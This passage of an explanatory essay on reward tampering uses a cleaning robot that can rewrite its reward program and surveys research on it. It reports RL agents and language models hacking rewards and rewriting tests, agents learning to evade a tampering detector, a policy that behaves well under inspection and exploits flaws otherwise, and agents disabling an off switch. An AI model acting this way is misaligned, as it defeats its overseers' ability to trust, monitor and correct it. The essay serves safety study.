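| 4 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The first trip changes only the last value, because when the robot made the earlier moves, none of the next states had a high value yet. At the dock, cleaning looks better until the fourth trip. Many systems store their experiences and replay them during training, so a single real trip can be enough.

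Q-learning can also put together a route that the robot has never completed in a single run. Once the doorway has a high value, the robot can learn to go there from the corridor even if it turns back before reaching the console. But every 35 in the table derives from a reward the robot received for rewriting the program. If the robot had only read about that reward, all the values would still be 0.

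### Once exploration finds the console

The policy-gradient robot first visits the console after a million shifts on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, that visit raises the console's logit by 2.5 and lowers cleaning's by 2.5, which makes the console about 150 times as likely. The second visit comes about 7,000 shifts later and raises the probability of choosing the console to about 2 percent. The third comes about 50 shifts after that and raises it to about 70 percent. The robot now prefers the console, though none of the three updates required it to represent the program or the link that carries the reward.

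Everitt and colleagues make this point with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". Olds and Milner's rats, for example, didn't need to know about electrodes to keep stimulating themselves. Everitt and colleagues add that people whose doctors implanted electrodes to treat mental illness showed similar effects. Reinforcement is enough to explain the rats' behavior, although the experiment doesn't rule out that they also expected the stimulation.

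A language model can learn to exploit a reward that it has no information about. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a small Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with an unannounced reward for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8 percent of stories at the start and took 11 training steps to reach half of them. "Midnight" started at 1.6 percent and took 18 steps, and "copper" started at 0.3 percent and took 45. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16 percent, was in almost 48 percent of stories after 100 steps and still rising. A hidden bonus for a word is a flaw in the reward function, so exploiting it is not a reward intervention. But the case isolates the effect of reinforcement well, because the prompt did not mention the word.

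The starting probability is only part of the explanation. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs in which Qwen models solved programming problems and could earn full reward by cheating. Some models that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach the point where they cheated in at least half of their attempts. The order of the problems and the learning rate also made a large difference. This is consistent with the gradient formula, whose second factor compares an action with everything else the model does. Prime Intellect found the same kind of competition between behaviors in a test with a different hidden word. The word took over after 38 steps when the official task was nearly impossible, and after 77 when the model could steadily improve at it.

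The takeover tended to happen earlier when there were more attempts per problem. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a better chance of finding a rare cheat. Their runs averaged about 59,000 attempts each. A cheat with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would appear in only about 6 percent of runs that long, and in the rest it would never be reinforced.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the console, because its language models can rewrite the program that computes their reward. Each model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle was in one file and the test for its solution was in another, and the model received its reward if the test passed. It could cheat by changing the target or by changing the test so that it always passed. All eight models could see both files, but only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning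 alone. The other six became better at the puzzle instead.

The researchers then fine-tuned those six models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which cheated, and trained them on reward again. All six began the reward training with cheating rates near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. The demonstrations also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model trained on reward alone changed the target to a number it could reach. Both the rate and the method are what one would expect if the demonstrations made one particular exploit more likely and reward then amplified it.

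Early exploits can also look accidental. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of cheating and searched its written reasoning for words such as "exploit" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 successful exploits followed reasoning that contained no such word. Later, only about one in six did. The model was trained to imitate examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and a word search can miss a plan that uses other words. But the result suggests that a model can find an exploit by accident before it reasons about exploits.

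### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Two 2020 DeepMind papers studied the same problem in a simulated 3D world. An ordinary simulator delivers the reward directly to the learning algorithm, so the agent cannot interfere with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed this protection by storing the reward as the distance between two blocks in the agent's surroundings. Pushing the first block corrupted the reward for one step, while pushing the second also corrupted every later reward.

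In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) then trained agents to collect apples there. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An agent with a secure reward collected apples worth an average of 14.8 per episode. A standard agent that read its reward from the blocks tampered with them in 78 percent of episodes and collected an average of 1.0. The secure-reward agent also disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, which suggests roughly how often this happened by accident.

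The researchers also trained a network to detect tampering and penalized the agent whenever the network detected any. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it still tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so undetected. It had learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one slightly at a time. The agent found this gap in the detector by trial and error, much as it had found the blocks.

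#### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues' remedy starts with a supervisor who rates how good each action would be, taking its later consequences into account. The agent learns to maximize the rating for its next action alone, so it has no reason to make detours in order to tamper later. Agents trained this way tampered in 18 or 26 percent of episodes, depending on the algorithm, and only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples.

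The second change is to draw two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, called the *query*. Suppose the supervisor gives cleaning a 1 and going to the console a 0, and anyone at the console can add 5 to whatever rating is on its way to the algorithm:

| What the robot does | Rating received if the query is "clean" | Rating received if the query is "go to the console" |
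|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the console | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary agent receives ratings only for what it does, so it compares a 1 for cleaning with a 5 for the console and learns to go to the console. With decoupling, the algorithm receives ratings from all four cells, and cleaning scores 1 higher in both rows. The robot may still go to the console sometimes, but doing so no longer reinforces the habit. Tampering rates fell with decoupling from 26 to 12 percent for the Q-learning agent and from 18 to 6 percent for the policy-gradient agent.

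The method's proof assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all queries by the same amount. Suppose the robot could instead add 5 only to ratings of the console. If it goes there with probability *p*, the average rating for the console is 5*p*, which exceeds the 1 for cleaning once *p* is above 0.2, so the method would work only while the robot rarely went there. Uesato and colleagues suspect that weaker guarantees might hold if such actions are rare enough. They also had a nearly ideal supervisor, a network trained with access to the secure reward. A person would find it harder to rate actions the agent never takes.

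Researchers have since moved on to language models, where the reward often comes from a test program or a model's grade. In the experiments by Africa and Ting, a model's inflated grade raised the reward only for the answer it graded, so the assumption of equal changes fails. *MONA* (2025) returns to learning from one step at a time. It trains the agent on the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An agent trained this way has no incentive to prepare a hack that raises its reward only in later steps, but it could still be rewarded for a hack it completes in a single step.

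### What different learning rules ignore

A learning rule can also make a policy insensitive to facts that affect its reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced, for instance by a supervisor. It compares Q-learning with two versions of SARSA and with evolution strategies. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but its update uses the value of a particular next action instead of the highest value of any action. Virtual SARSA uses an action the policy would choose, and empirical SARSA uses the action the agent carries out after any replacement. Evolution strategies vary the whole policy and favour the variants that earn the most total reward.

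In the main test, an agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or for real. The simulated task gave a reward of 0 for honest work and 1 for exploiting a flaw, while the real one gave 2 and 3. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor first checked whether the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor replaced the agent's real action with an abort, which carried a penalty of 3. Ten percent of the time, the agent ended up in the task it hadn't chosen. The average returns in the last column follow from these numbers.

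| Learning method | Task chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | real | exploits | tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | works honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

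Choosing the real task and working honestly in both would have earned 1.8. Q-learning never learns this, because it attributes the penalty of 3 to the abort rather than to the behaviour that provoked it. It values entering the real task as if it could carry out its best action there. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA, if they keep trying every action in every state, learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever replaced an action. Empirical SARSA accounts for future replacements, so it avoids the real task, but it ignores the effect of its current choice on the supervisor.

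Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw otherwise. The method only compares the total rewards of different policies, and the deceptive policy earned the most. It does not model a supervisor or an intention to deceive one. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable here, despite their low returns, because these methods make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

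The same difference appeared in two grid worlds. In one, agents trained with Q-learning or virtual SARSA left an off switch alone, while agents trained with the other two methods learned to disable it. In the other, the Q-learning and virtual SARSA agents drank a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made many of their later moves random. The other agents avoided the whisky. A method that ignores interference with an agent's actions does so whether the interference comes from a supervisor or from the whisky.

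Q-learning is not safe around a console, because although it ignores changes to its actions, a changed reward directly enters its update as *r*. The standard agent that tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes used a form of Q-learning. A designer can make a model-free agent insensitive to an off switch by choosing the right update, but would need something like decoupling to make it insensitive to a reward it has already received for tampering.

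### Telling a habit from a plan

A robot that cleans every day might have compared cleaning with the console and found cleaning better, or it might be repeating what earned reward before. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can change what the robot knows without giving it new rewarded practice, then watch its next choice. The robot should change its choice at once if it is planning, but not if it is acting from habit.

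Psychologists used this test on animals long before anyone applied it to machines. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. On the eleventh day they put food at the end, and by the next day these rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had been finding food there from the start. One meal was too little to reinforce each turn, so the rats must have learned something about the layout while they had no reward. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* studies it with reinforcement learning, and notes that model-free methods need many interactions with the environment and have to relearn their policy when it changes.

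*Outcome devaluation* tests the use of new knowledge more directly. In experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson around 1980, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters fed the rats pellets and made them ill, so the rats came to dislike the pellets. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets, because a rat that received one and disliked it could have learned from that experience to stop pressing. Moderately trained rats pressed less from the start, which means they combined what they knew about the lever with what they had just learned about the pellets. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing about as much as before, even though they no longer wanted the pellets.

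In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation in which the brain has both a planner that searches through the likely consequences of actions and a model-free system that stores action values. Each system estimates how uncertain its values are, and the more certain one controls the choice. After little experience, the planner has the advantage because a single new fact can improve its estimate of every plan that involves that fact. The stored values improve slowly, but after long training they become reliable, while the planner still makes errors because a long search is hard to carry out accurately. The stored values then control the choice, and the behaviour becomes a habit. The account also predicts that actions close to the reward stay sensitive to devaluation for longer, since they need only a short search.

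The experimenter would add the fact about the console to the cleaning robot's memory between shifts, disconnect the reward, and watch where the robot goes first. A planning robot would go to the console, while a robot whose policy doesn't use the new memory would keep cleaning. The result would be harder to interpret with a language model, because it may have learned to respond to facts in its input.

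Experiments with artificial agents have mostly used a weaker version, in which the reward moves and the agent has to find it again. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), model-free agents kept returning to the old location for many episodes after the reward moved, which made them less likely to discover the new one. Agents that stored predictions of which places they would visit changed their behaviour within a few episodes.

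### The successor representation

Those faster agents used a method between planning and stored action values. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in each place later on. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* writes it as

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

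where $I(s_t = s')$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s'$ at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The superscript $\pi$ is a reminder that these expected visits depend on the agent's policy. If $R(s')$ is the reward in state $s'$, the value of a state is the sum of expected visits multiplied by rewards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,R(s')$$

The agent can learn the visits and the rewards separately, using the same kind of step-by-step correction as Q-learning. If a reward changes, the agent can recompute every value immediately without searching, but if a route changes, its stored visits are out of date and it has to correct them through experience.

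The fact about the console can take either form. Suppose the robot has learned that it spends ten steps on dirty floor during a cleaning shift, and three steps in the corridor and seven in the corner when it goes to the console. A step on dirty floor is worth 1 and a step elsewhere is worth 0, so cleaning scores 10 and going to the corner scores 0. If the robot then learns that every step in the corner brings a reward of 5, going there scores 7 × 5 = 35, and the robot does so on its next shift.

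Now suppose the technician sometimes switches the office to a test mode in which every step brings a reward of 5. The robot has experienced this mode and stored its reward correctly. It then learns that a button in the corner starts test mode. This fact is about which states follow which actions, and the robot's stored visits still predict no steps in test mode after it presses the button. Pressing the button therefore scores 0 × 5 = 0, and the robot goes on cleaning even though it has stored both the test-mode reward and the fact about the button.

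| How the robot chooses | Learns that time in the corner is rewarded | Learns that the button starts test mode |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with an updated world model | goes at once | goes at once |
| Successor representation | goes at once | keeps cleaning until its expected visits change |
| Stored action values or a trained policy | keeps cleaning | keeps cleaning |

A new reward may have no effect if the robot's old policy kept it away from the place where the reward is. If the robot always turned back at the doorway, its expected visits from the corridor include almost no time in the corner. Multiplying those visits by the new reward of 5 changes the corridor's value very little, even though the robot could easily walk through the door. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the successor representation gives values for any reward function, but only for a fixed policy.

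This complicates the devaluation test, because an agent can pass it without planning. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes two versions for people, and researchers had traditionally taken success in either as a sign of model-based learning. Participants first see two sequences of pictures that end in different rewards. In *reward revaluation*, they then see the later pictures again with the rewards swapped. In *transition revaluation*, the last pictures keep their rewards, but the middle pictures swap which last picture they lead to. Participants then choose between the two starting pictures, which they haven't seen since the change. A planner should do equally well in both versions, but an agent with a successor representation should succeed only in reward revaluation.

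People fall somewhere in between. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) reports that participants in a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues adapted significantly better to changed rewards (reward revaluation) than to changed routes (transition revaluation), though they had some success with both. A planner that learns rewards faster than routes might produce the same pattern. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a test of that possibility in which only the rewards changed, but in a way that made a different later choice best. People did about as badly as when the routes changed, whereas a planner that learns rewards quickly would have done better. Some of their success with changed routes may not require planning either. The 2019 paper reproduced it with a successor representation that tracks how its uncertain predictions vary together,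 so that evidence about one part of a route also corrects predictions from places the agent hasn't revisited.

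## Systems that combine search with trained policies

The planning robot searches before every decision, while the robot trained by model-free learning never searches. Many real systems combine search with a trained policy, so a fact about the reward channel can affect their actions through search, through training on experience generated by a world model, or through reasoning that the agent writes down for itself.

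### Direct and amortized optimization

*Direct optimization* solves each problem when it comes up. In situation *s*, the agent scores the available actions or plans and takes the best one:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a J(s,a)$$

Here *J* is the score, for example the predicted reward. *Amortized optimization* starts from a collection *D* of situations and good answers, and adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$ until its outputs come close to those answers:

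$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim D}\left[L\bigl(a^*, f_\phi(s)\bigr)\right]$$

The loss *L* measures error, so training minimizes it, and versions of this formula with a maximum are wrong. In a new situation, the agent only computes $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. Reinforcement learning has no ready-made answers, so during training it looks for parameters that maximize the average of $J(s, f_\phi(s))$ over the situations the agent meets.

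The terms come from statistics, where the task is to infer an unknown quantity $\theta$ from data *x*. The direct method fits a new approximation $q_\lambda$ for every *x*:

$$\lambda^*(x) = \arg\min_\lambda \; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\lambda(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid x)\bigr)$$

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula minimizes over $\lambda$, the settings of the approximation. Some accounts mistakenly minimize over $\theta$, but the divergence already averages over every value of $\theta$. The amortized method trains one network to output a good $\lambda$ for any *x*.

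Some AI safety researchers conclude from this distinction that amortized optimizers should become safer with more computing power, as long as their training data contain nothing dangerous. An amortized optimizer uses the extra power to match its training data more closely, while a direct optimizer can use it to search further and may end up doing something unlike anything it did before. On this view, the main risk with an amortized optimizer is that it generalizes badly to new situations.

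One objection is that $f_\phi$ can be any computation that fits in the network, including a search. If searching is the best way to find the right answers, training may produce a network that searches. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network searches, because a large collection of learned rules of thumb can produce behaviour that looks like planning.

### Search guided by a trained policy

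AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, has the rules of the game as an exact model. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability *P* for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, the program runs many simulations from the current position. At every position along the way, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

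where *Q* is the average result of the move so far, $N(s)$ counts the simulations that passed through the position, $N(s,a)$ counts those that tried the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the trained policy considers likely and that few simulations have tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network's estimate takes the place of the rest of the game.

Suppose the cleaning robot chooses between cleaning and the console in this way, and its model correctly describes the console. We can divide the scores by 35, so that cleaning is worth 0.29 and the console 1, set *c* to 1, and count an untried option as 0. We also assume that one simulation is enough to reveal the console's full score. How soon the search first tries the console then depends on the trained policy:

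| Probability that the policy gives the console | Simulations before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | about 23 |
| 1 percent | about 1,000 |
| one in a million | about 80 billion |

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training, so a search of that size would miss the console if the policy gave it a probability of 1 percent. To avoid such misses during training, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the probabilities for the first move of each search, with a weight of one quarter. The noise doesn't affect moves deeper in the search.

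Once a simulation has found the console, the console's average result is 1, and almost all later simulations go there. AlphaZero then trains its policy to give each move a probability equal to its share of the simulations. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe this as distilling the effort of planning into the policy. The fact about the console thus passes from the model through the search to the policy. If an engineer later deletes the fact from the model, a robot that still searches will predict no reward at the console and can return to cleaning. But a robot that uses the trained policy without the search will keep going to the console until someone retrains it.

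AlphaZero's search cannot find a way to interfere with its own reward, because its model contains the board and the rules for winning but not the computer that records the result. The risk arises in systems that learn their model from observed rewards, as MuZero does.

### Training on imagined experience

Richard Sutton's *Dyna*, from around 1990, uses a world model during training instead of when the agent chooses an action. The agent learns the model from real experience, then applies its usual learning rule to steps simulated by the model. In the Q-learning example, reading about the console's reward left every value along the route at 0. If the robot's world model contains the route and the reward of 35, four updates on simulated steps, starting with the rewrite and working back to the dock, raise all four values to 35 before the robot has moved. On its next shift, the robot goes to the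 console without searching.

The simplest version of Dyna simulates only steps the agent has already taken, so the robot would need at least one real reward from the console. *Dreamer*, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a neural network model that can also make predictions about untried actions. In training, the policy acts inside the model for about 15 steps, starting from situations the agent has encountered, and is reinforced with the predicted rewards. Outside training, the policy acts without a search. If a Dreamer robot had seen its reward jump when a technician used the console, its model might predict the same jump for the robot's own use of the console, and the robot might then practise going there inside the model.

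The policy also chooses the imagined actions, so the robot still has to explore. If it goes to the console in one real shift out of a million, it does so in one imagined shift out of a million too. But if it imagines 1,000 shifts for every real one, its first imagined visit comes after about 1,000 real shifts on average, instead of a million. A supervisor watching the office would not see these early attempts, because they take place inside the model.

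In the interview with Hear This Idea, Michael Cohen uses this difference to answer an argument from evolution. The argument is that evolution selected people for having many descendants, yet few people explicitly aim for that, so training on reward may not produce agents that aim at reward either. Cohen replies that evolution can test a disposition only in real lives, and sperm banks haven't existed long enough for people to have evolved to use them. A training algorithm with a world model, by contrast, can identify circumstances in which a habit would stop earning reward, even if the agent has never encountered them, and train the policy on imagined examples.

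When a policy learns from imagined steps, it is less reassuring that the robot never touched the console during training. The model must also be right about the unfamiliar case, or the policy will learn from outcomes that wouldn't occur. The effect depends on how training scores the imagined steps. If training uses the reward that the robot would observe, the robot learns to rewrite the program. If it uses the current reward function, every imagined visit to the console scores 0, and the robot learns to stay away.

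### Reasoning in text

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it reads all the text it has written so far before producing the next one, so the text can hold intermediate results. Although a trained policy produces every token, the model can carry out a search in its text by writing down a plan, predicting how it would turn out, rejecting it and trying another.

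Suppose a language model controls the cleaning robot, and its instructions mention that the console sets the reward. The model might write that going to the console would bring a reward of 35 and cleaning only 10, then send the robot to the console. It would have used the fact in a single piece of reasoning and acted on it, without further training or any earlier reward from the console. If the model were still in training, the reward that followed could reinforce both the reasoning and the trip.

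Unlike the planner's formula, this process does not require the model to choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. The model could write down both numbers and still clean, because someone asked for a clean floor. But if a separate program scores the model's plans and carries out the best one, like the company that sends out the highest-rated of sixteen answers, that program is a planner in the full sense, and the language model only supplies its candidates.

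| System | Where it uses the fact | How the fact changes what the agent does | What may prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero with a learned model | the model it searches | the search finds the plan, and training copies it into the policy | the policy gives the plan a low probability and the search is short |
| Dyna or Dreamer | the model it trains on | imagined rewards change the policy in advance | the agent never imagines the visit, or training scores it with the current reward function |
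| Language model that reasons in text | its instructions or its own memory | written steps lead to a decision | the reasoning leaves the fact out, or the model chooses by something other than reward |

### Search inside a trained network

Some of the best evidence that networks can learn to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free agent that runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. Like a planner, it plays better with extra time to compute, and later work found that it beats MuZero at Sokoban. But the agent might get these results from good rules of thumb rather than search.

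Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal workings of such an agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Their network had three layers, ran three rounds of computation per move, and was trained on 250 million steps of play.

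The researchers trained *linear probes*, which are simple readouts of the network's internal activity. For each square of the 8-by-8 board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it again and in which direction. The smaller probes had 160 parameters and used only the activity at that square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar probes trained only on the board, so the information was already in the network rather than computed by the probes.

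Together, the predictions usually traced routes from boxes to targets, and the researchers could watch the routes change as the network computed. In one puzzle, the network began with a short route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. It extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. The researchers could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by altering the activity that represented its plan. This test was essential because a probe can also detect information that a network never uses.

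Erik Jenner and colleagues found something similar in 2024 when they studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. In certain positions, the network's choice of move depended unusually strongly on its activity at squares that would matter only later in the best line of play. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. That figure applies only to positions where the network finds a single best line, so the study shows that the network looks ahead along one line but doesn't show that it compares many. The network had learned by imitating a search, and looking ahead would help it do that.

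Neither study shows that a network searches for reward. The Sokoban probes looked for squares and pushes, and a network can plan in those terms without predicting reward. A trained cleaning robot might search internally for the shortest way to the dirt and treat the console as an obstacle. If it instead compared routes by expected reward, the same ability would take it to the console. Finding search inside a network therefore does not show which goal the network acquired in training.

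#### The theorem on world models

A network that searches internally needs some way to predict what its actions will do. The theorem by Richens and colleagues, that sufficiently general agents must have learned a predictive model, also puts a limit on the model's errors. Their agents receive a goal as an instruction, which may consist of *n* sub-goals in sequence, and succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an analyst who sees only the agent's choices can recover an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

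$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the agent might succeed either by getting a sticky door to open more than 30 times in 50 attempts or by getting it to open 30 times or fewer. A competent agent commits to the likelier alternative, so its choice shows roughly whether the door opens more than 60 percent of the time. The analyst can narrow down the probability by giving the agent enough of these goals.

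For an event with a probability of 0.5 and goals with 51 steps, an optimal agent reveals the probability to within 0.1, and an agent that succeeds half as often reveals it to within about 0.14. The bound is much weaker for rare events. With the same goals and an optimal agent, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 can be up to about 0.006, roughly six times the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about that event.

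Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that the result still holds with partial observation and randomness, and proves a version for less general agents. Agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of an action are an exception, since they can be optimal without containing a world model.

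The theorem leaves open whether the agent plans with its model. It also doesn't cover knowledge of reward, because its environments have no rewards. An agent that can put the console into any setting on request must know how to change the setting, but it may not know that the setting determines its own reward.

### Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts itself

The idea that amortized agents become safer as they improve also has a theoretical counterexample. Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023 as a version of AIXI that learns a policy instead of planning. It keeps AIXI's weighted mixture $\xi$ of possible environments and adds a similar mixture $\zeta$ of possible policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. After a history *h* of actions and observations, it takes the action

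$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$$

The value $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$ is the return the agent expects in $\xi$ if it takes action *a* now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent optimizes only its next action. That action is at least as good as the actions $\zeta$ predicts are on average, and $\zeta$ then learns from it, so the agent keeps predicting slightly improved versions of itself.

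Suppose Self-AIXI controls the cleaning robot and knows what the console does. After it leaves the dock, it has three more moves before the program is rewritten. If it expects to make each of them with probability *q*, and to earn nothing otherwise, leaving the dock is worth $35q^3$. This exceeds the 10 for cleaning only if *q* is above about 0.66. AIXI would compare 35 with 10, because it plans all four moves itself. But if Self-AIXI ever reached the console, it would rewrite the program immediately. It would then expect to do so again in similar situations, which would make the earlier moves more attractive.

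#### When its values converge to AIXI's

Let $\Delta(h)$ be the difference between the best value that any policy could achieve in the mixture $\xi$, which is AIXI's value, and the value of Self-AIXI. The proof by Catt and colleagues that this difference goes to zero has two main conditions:

- The true environment is among the environments in $\xi$, and Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$, both with positive weight.
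- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". With *e* for what the agent observes after an action, and the average taken over histories that Self-AIXI produces, this means that from some point on

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\right] \le (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(hae)\right], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The left side is the agent's shortfall relative to AIXI after the next action that would make this shortfall largest. The right side involves the shortfall after the action the agent actually takes. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the first shortfall can be at most about 11 percent larger than the second. Under these conditions, the expected value of $\Delta$ goes to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment.

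This compares values according to the mixture $\xi$. For the two agents' values to converge in the true environment as well, $\xi$ must come to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI. This is demanding because Self-AIXI has only seen the results of its own behaviour.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that the second main condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". In Wyeth's counterexample, an agent wants to get from one island to another and can swim, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it doesn't trust itself to swim, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. The cleaning robot has the same problem at the dock when *q* is below 0.66.

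Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove this condition by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability. Sooner or later the agent jumps in and learns what it does next. They prove that its value eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible value in the true environment, and the margin depends on how often the agent acts at random. They still assume that the agent's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$. Mathematicians can construct policy classes that satisfy this assumption with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

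Kim and Lee also define AIQI, a model-free agent that has no explicit world model and makes no plans. It learns to predict the return that will follow each of its actions, usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, and occasionally acts at random. If its class of predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour, it also ends up within a chosen margin of the best possible value. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, under their theorem the agent acts at random at most once in a thousand steps. This result is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues because that theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals on request, and AIQI pursues only its reward.

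#### What happens to the hope for safer limits

An amortized agent can thus approach the reward of a perfect planner. If taking control of the reward channel is the only way to earn nearly that much, an agent that meets these conditions will eventually do so. Any hope for safer behaviour in the limit therefore has to rest on a fixed set of training data, not on amortization. Self-AIXI has no fixed set, because it learns from its own actions as they improve. Kim and Lee show that AIQI can fall short of optimal behaviour when it learns from a history that another policy produced, because it then values each action as if that policy would choose the actions that follow.

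None of these results gives a useful estimate of how long convergence takes, and no real network meets their conditions. Approaching AIXI's value doesn't always mean doing well either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI firmly believes that any departure from an arbitrary policy will bring zero reward for ever. If that policy earns a tolerable reward, AIXI sticks to it and never learns that the belief was false, so with such a prior about cleaning, it would leave the console alone.

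### Staying close to an imitation policy

If safety depends on fixed data, a designer could train one policy to imitate trusted people and penalize the reward-maximizing agent for departing from it. Developers commonly do this when they train language models on reward, with the original text-predicting model as the *base policy*. The penalty is a KL divergence between the agent's policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\beta$, here over whole courses of action *x*:

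$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}$$

If the base policy would do something once in a million times and the agent always does it, the divergence is log 1,000,000, or about 14 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the base policy would never do it, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules it out.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an imitator can't safely give zero probability to actions people would never take. Suppose the base policy imitates human cleaners, none of whom has ever touched the console. If all the lights in the office turn green for the first time, the imitator has no data on what cleaners do under green lights, so it has to leave many possibilities open, including that they touch the console.

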